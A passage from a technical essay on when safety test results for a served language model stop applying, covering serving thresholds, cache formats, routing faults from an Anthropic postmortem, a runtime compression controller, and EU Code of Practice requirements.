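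Effects don't always change gradually, though, because serving software often switches to a different routine at some threshold. According to the vLLM project, its software can switch between two ways of adding up results across GPUs depending on the batch size, for data of certain sizes. An operator who has tested a batch size on each side of such a switch has tested both routines, and any batch size in between uses one of them. But if the software uses a third routine only for medium-sized batches, tests of small and large batches will miss it.

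Testing only the shortest and longest contexts can miss differences at intermediate lengths. In Kadadekar's context-length sweep of Llama 3.2 3B, the safe rates with the two caches were nearly the same at both extremes but differed by several points in between.

Interpolation doesn't work for factors that have no intermediate values. For example, E4M3 and E5M2 are both FP8 formats, but they aren't points on a scale, so an operator can't interpolate between their results. Certifying a combination of two settings because each passed separately isn't interpolation either, since it assumes that the factors don't interact. To interpolate safely, an operator should find out where the software switches routines, test on both sides of each switch, and include at least one combination from the middle of the range.

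### What voids a certificate

A certificate covers specific configurations, so it stops applying when the service changes to a different one, even if nobody notices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how this happened to its own service in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The incidents affected the quality of answers, and the postmortem gives no refusal rates, but the same failures could affect a safety result.

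On 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began to be misrouted to servers configured for an upcoming context window of 1 million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

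An average can hide this kind of failure. Suppose the wrong servers gave unsafe answers 10 percentage points more often. With 16% of traffic going to them, the rate for the whole service would rise by only 1.6 points, and the service would probably pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin and enough prompts. Because of the sticky routing, the same users would keep facing the full 10-point increase. An operator therefore has to test each group of servers separately and log which group handled each request.

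Another fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates for the next token, and a compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug's appearance also depended on whether debugging tools were on, so even investigating it could change the configuration.

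Anthropic already checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups. Its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Those evaluations would catch a routing error that no test before release could have found.

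Changing a model's instructions can also invalidate earlier test results. InfoQ (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic added limits on answer length to a system prompt after weeks of internal tests had shown no problem. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality for two models, and the company withdrew the change four days after releasing it.

| Change | Reason for doubt | What to run again |
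|---|---|---|
| Weights, including a new 4-bit build | Builds of the same model can differ widely in refusals | The full safety evaluation |
| Number format | Qwen2.5 7B lost 7 of 99 refusals with E4M3 and 30 of 99 with E5M2 | The comparison with the 16-bit cache |
| Engine version | An update can replace kernels or change defaults | A fixed list of prompts, then the full comparison if the flips exceed the noise floor |
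| Kernels | A different attention kernel reworded 39% to 55% of answers in Verma's tests | The same |
| Hardware | The FP8 fault in Nvidia's Hopper GPUs is absent from Blackwell | The same, at the longest context in use |
| Routing | Requests may reach servers that nobody tested | The fixed list, on every group of servers |
| System prompt, scaffold or sampling defaults | The model reads different text or chooses tokens differently | The full safety evaluation |

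Outputs that are identical in one setup can also differ in another. Rane warns that the result holds for the kernels of one version of vLLM, and that a feature would no longer be exact if it fell back to an ordinary kernel in another version or on another GPU.

For services that stay within its certificate, Banterhearts recommends an alarm for even one flipped refusal of a harmful request. Ordinary traffic can't trigger this alarm because each request runs with only one cache, so the operator would have to send a fixed list of prompts to both caches at regular intervals. A single flip would also be consistent with a 1% limit, which allows three in 300 prompts, so it should lead to a closer look and a larger sample before anyone withdraws the certificate.

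### Can a server enforce the limit as it runs?

All of these certificates rest on tests run in advance. Wei and Liu (2026), in *Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression*, propose controlling the damage during each request instead. Each time the server is about to write keys and values to the cache, their controller calculates an upper limit on the rounding error that compression would cause and adds it to a running total for the request. If the total would exceed the request's budget, the server stores that data without the extra compression.

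Earlier methods divided an allowed failure probability δ among the writes in advance, giving write number *t*, counted from zero, a share of

δ / ((t + 1)(t + 2))

With δ at 5%, the first three writes get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the thousandth gets about 0.000005%. Long requests soon have nothing left to spend, and Wei and Liu found that this budget ran out on every one of them. Their replacement limits the accumulated loss directly. If *L* is the loss from each write and *B* the budget, it guarantees that

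P(the sum of L exceeds B at any point in the request) ≤ δ

The sum stayed within its limit at all 352,333 decisions in one run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large mixture-of-experts model. In a later run with settings fixed beforehand, the server had to store 14% of writes exactly, compared with 30% under the older method. The controller added 3.8% to the running time.

This is an attractive idea for serving factors that a tester can't enumerate, because the controller responds to the actual request, whatever its length or content. Wei and Liu had a computer check the proofs, so the mathematics is probably sound. The trouble lies in what the budget measures, which is error in the stored numbers and not any change in the answer. They link the two, for a single reading of the cache, by

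shift in attention ≤ tanh(a × w)

where *w* is the largest error the controller accepts and *a* is about 1.51 for this model. To keep the shift below 5%, *w* would have to be 0.0332. The deployed setting was 35.34, which is 1,064 times as large, and at that value the formula allows a shift of 100%. It therefore guarantees nothing about the attention at the setting that ran.

Wei and Liu also measured the effect on the next token directly, using 80 text histories from a pool of 148 they had built. The average shift in the token probabilities ranged from 0.000002 to 0.26, depending on the history. They conclude with 99% confidence that at most 9.3% of further draws from the pool would produce a shift above 0.41. A shift that large could lower the chance that an answer opens with a refusal from 90% to 49%. The histories are shortened versions of a few texts, and Wei and Liu say that the bound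 doesn't extend to live traffic.

Even under a tight limit, a tiny shift at temperature zero can still reverse a near-tie between refusing and complying. The proposal also doesn't test refusals. In its main quality check, the model had to find facts in long texts, and every configuration got a perfect score, including one that compressed everything without the controller. That check therefore can't show that the controller prevented any failure. For now, the method could supplement a safety certificate but not replace one. A useful next experiment would check whether refusals are lost more often on requests that use more of their budget.

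### What regulators ask for and developers disclose

European rules allow developers to reuse some results. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but they don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Developers have to work out when that is, and could use decision rules like those above to justify their answer.

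One of the Code's recitals also says that an assessment should include the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as developers can reasonably foresee them, because these can affect how well safeguards work. Between full assessments, developers must run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define. The Code's examples include changes in user access and in the computing power used to run the model. A developer could make a new cache format or engine version a trigger point, though the Code doesn't require it.

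Its rule on matching deployment is meant to keep testers from underestimating what a model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring testers to draw out a model's abilities in a way that matches how people are expected to use it and what misusers could do. The examples include computation per answer, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, but not batch size or cache precision. A developer could therefore follow the rule closely and still test refusals on an idle server with a 16-bit cache.

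The Code normally requires developers to bring in independent evaluators, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes an exemption for models already shown to be comparably safe. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. Such a test may be unreliable for a compressed copy, since some copies in the experiments with compressed weights lost many refusals while their quality scores barely changed.

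The disclosures that the Future of Life Institute compares in its review of eight developers' models are also about effort, such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results from five attempts at each task in tests on biological and chemical weapons. These details help a reader judge how hard the testers pushed, but they don't identify the configuration, which an outside operator needs in order to apply any of the rules above. To identify it, a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, would have to give the weight and cache formats, the engine version and kernels, the hardware, the sampling settings, and the batch sizes and context lengths that the tests actually reached. It would also have to state which of these differ in the public service.
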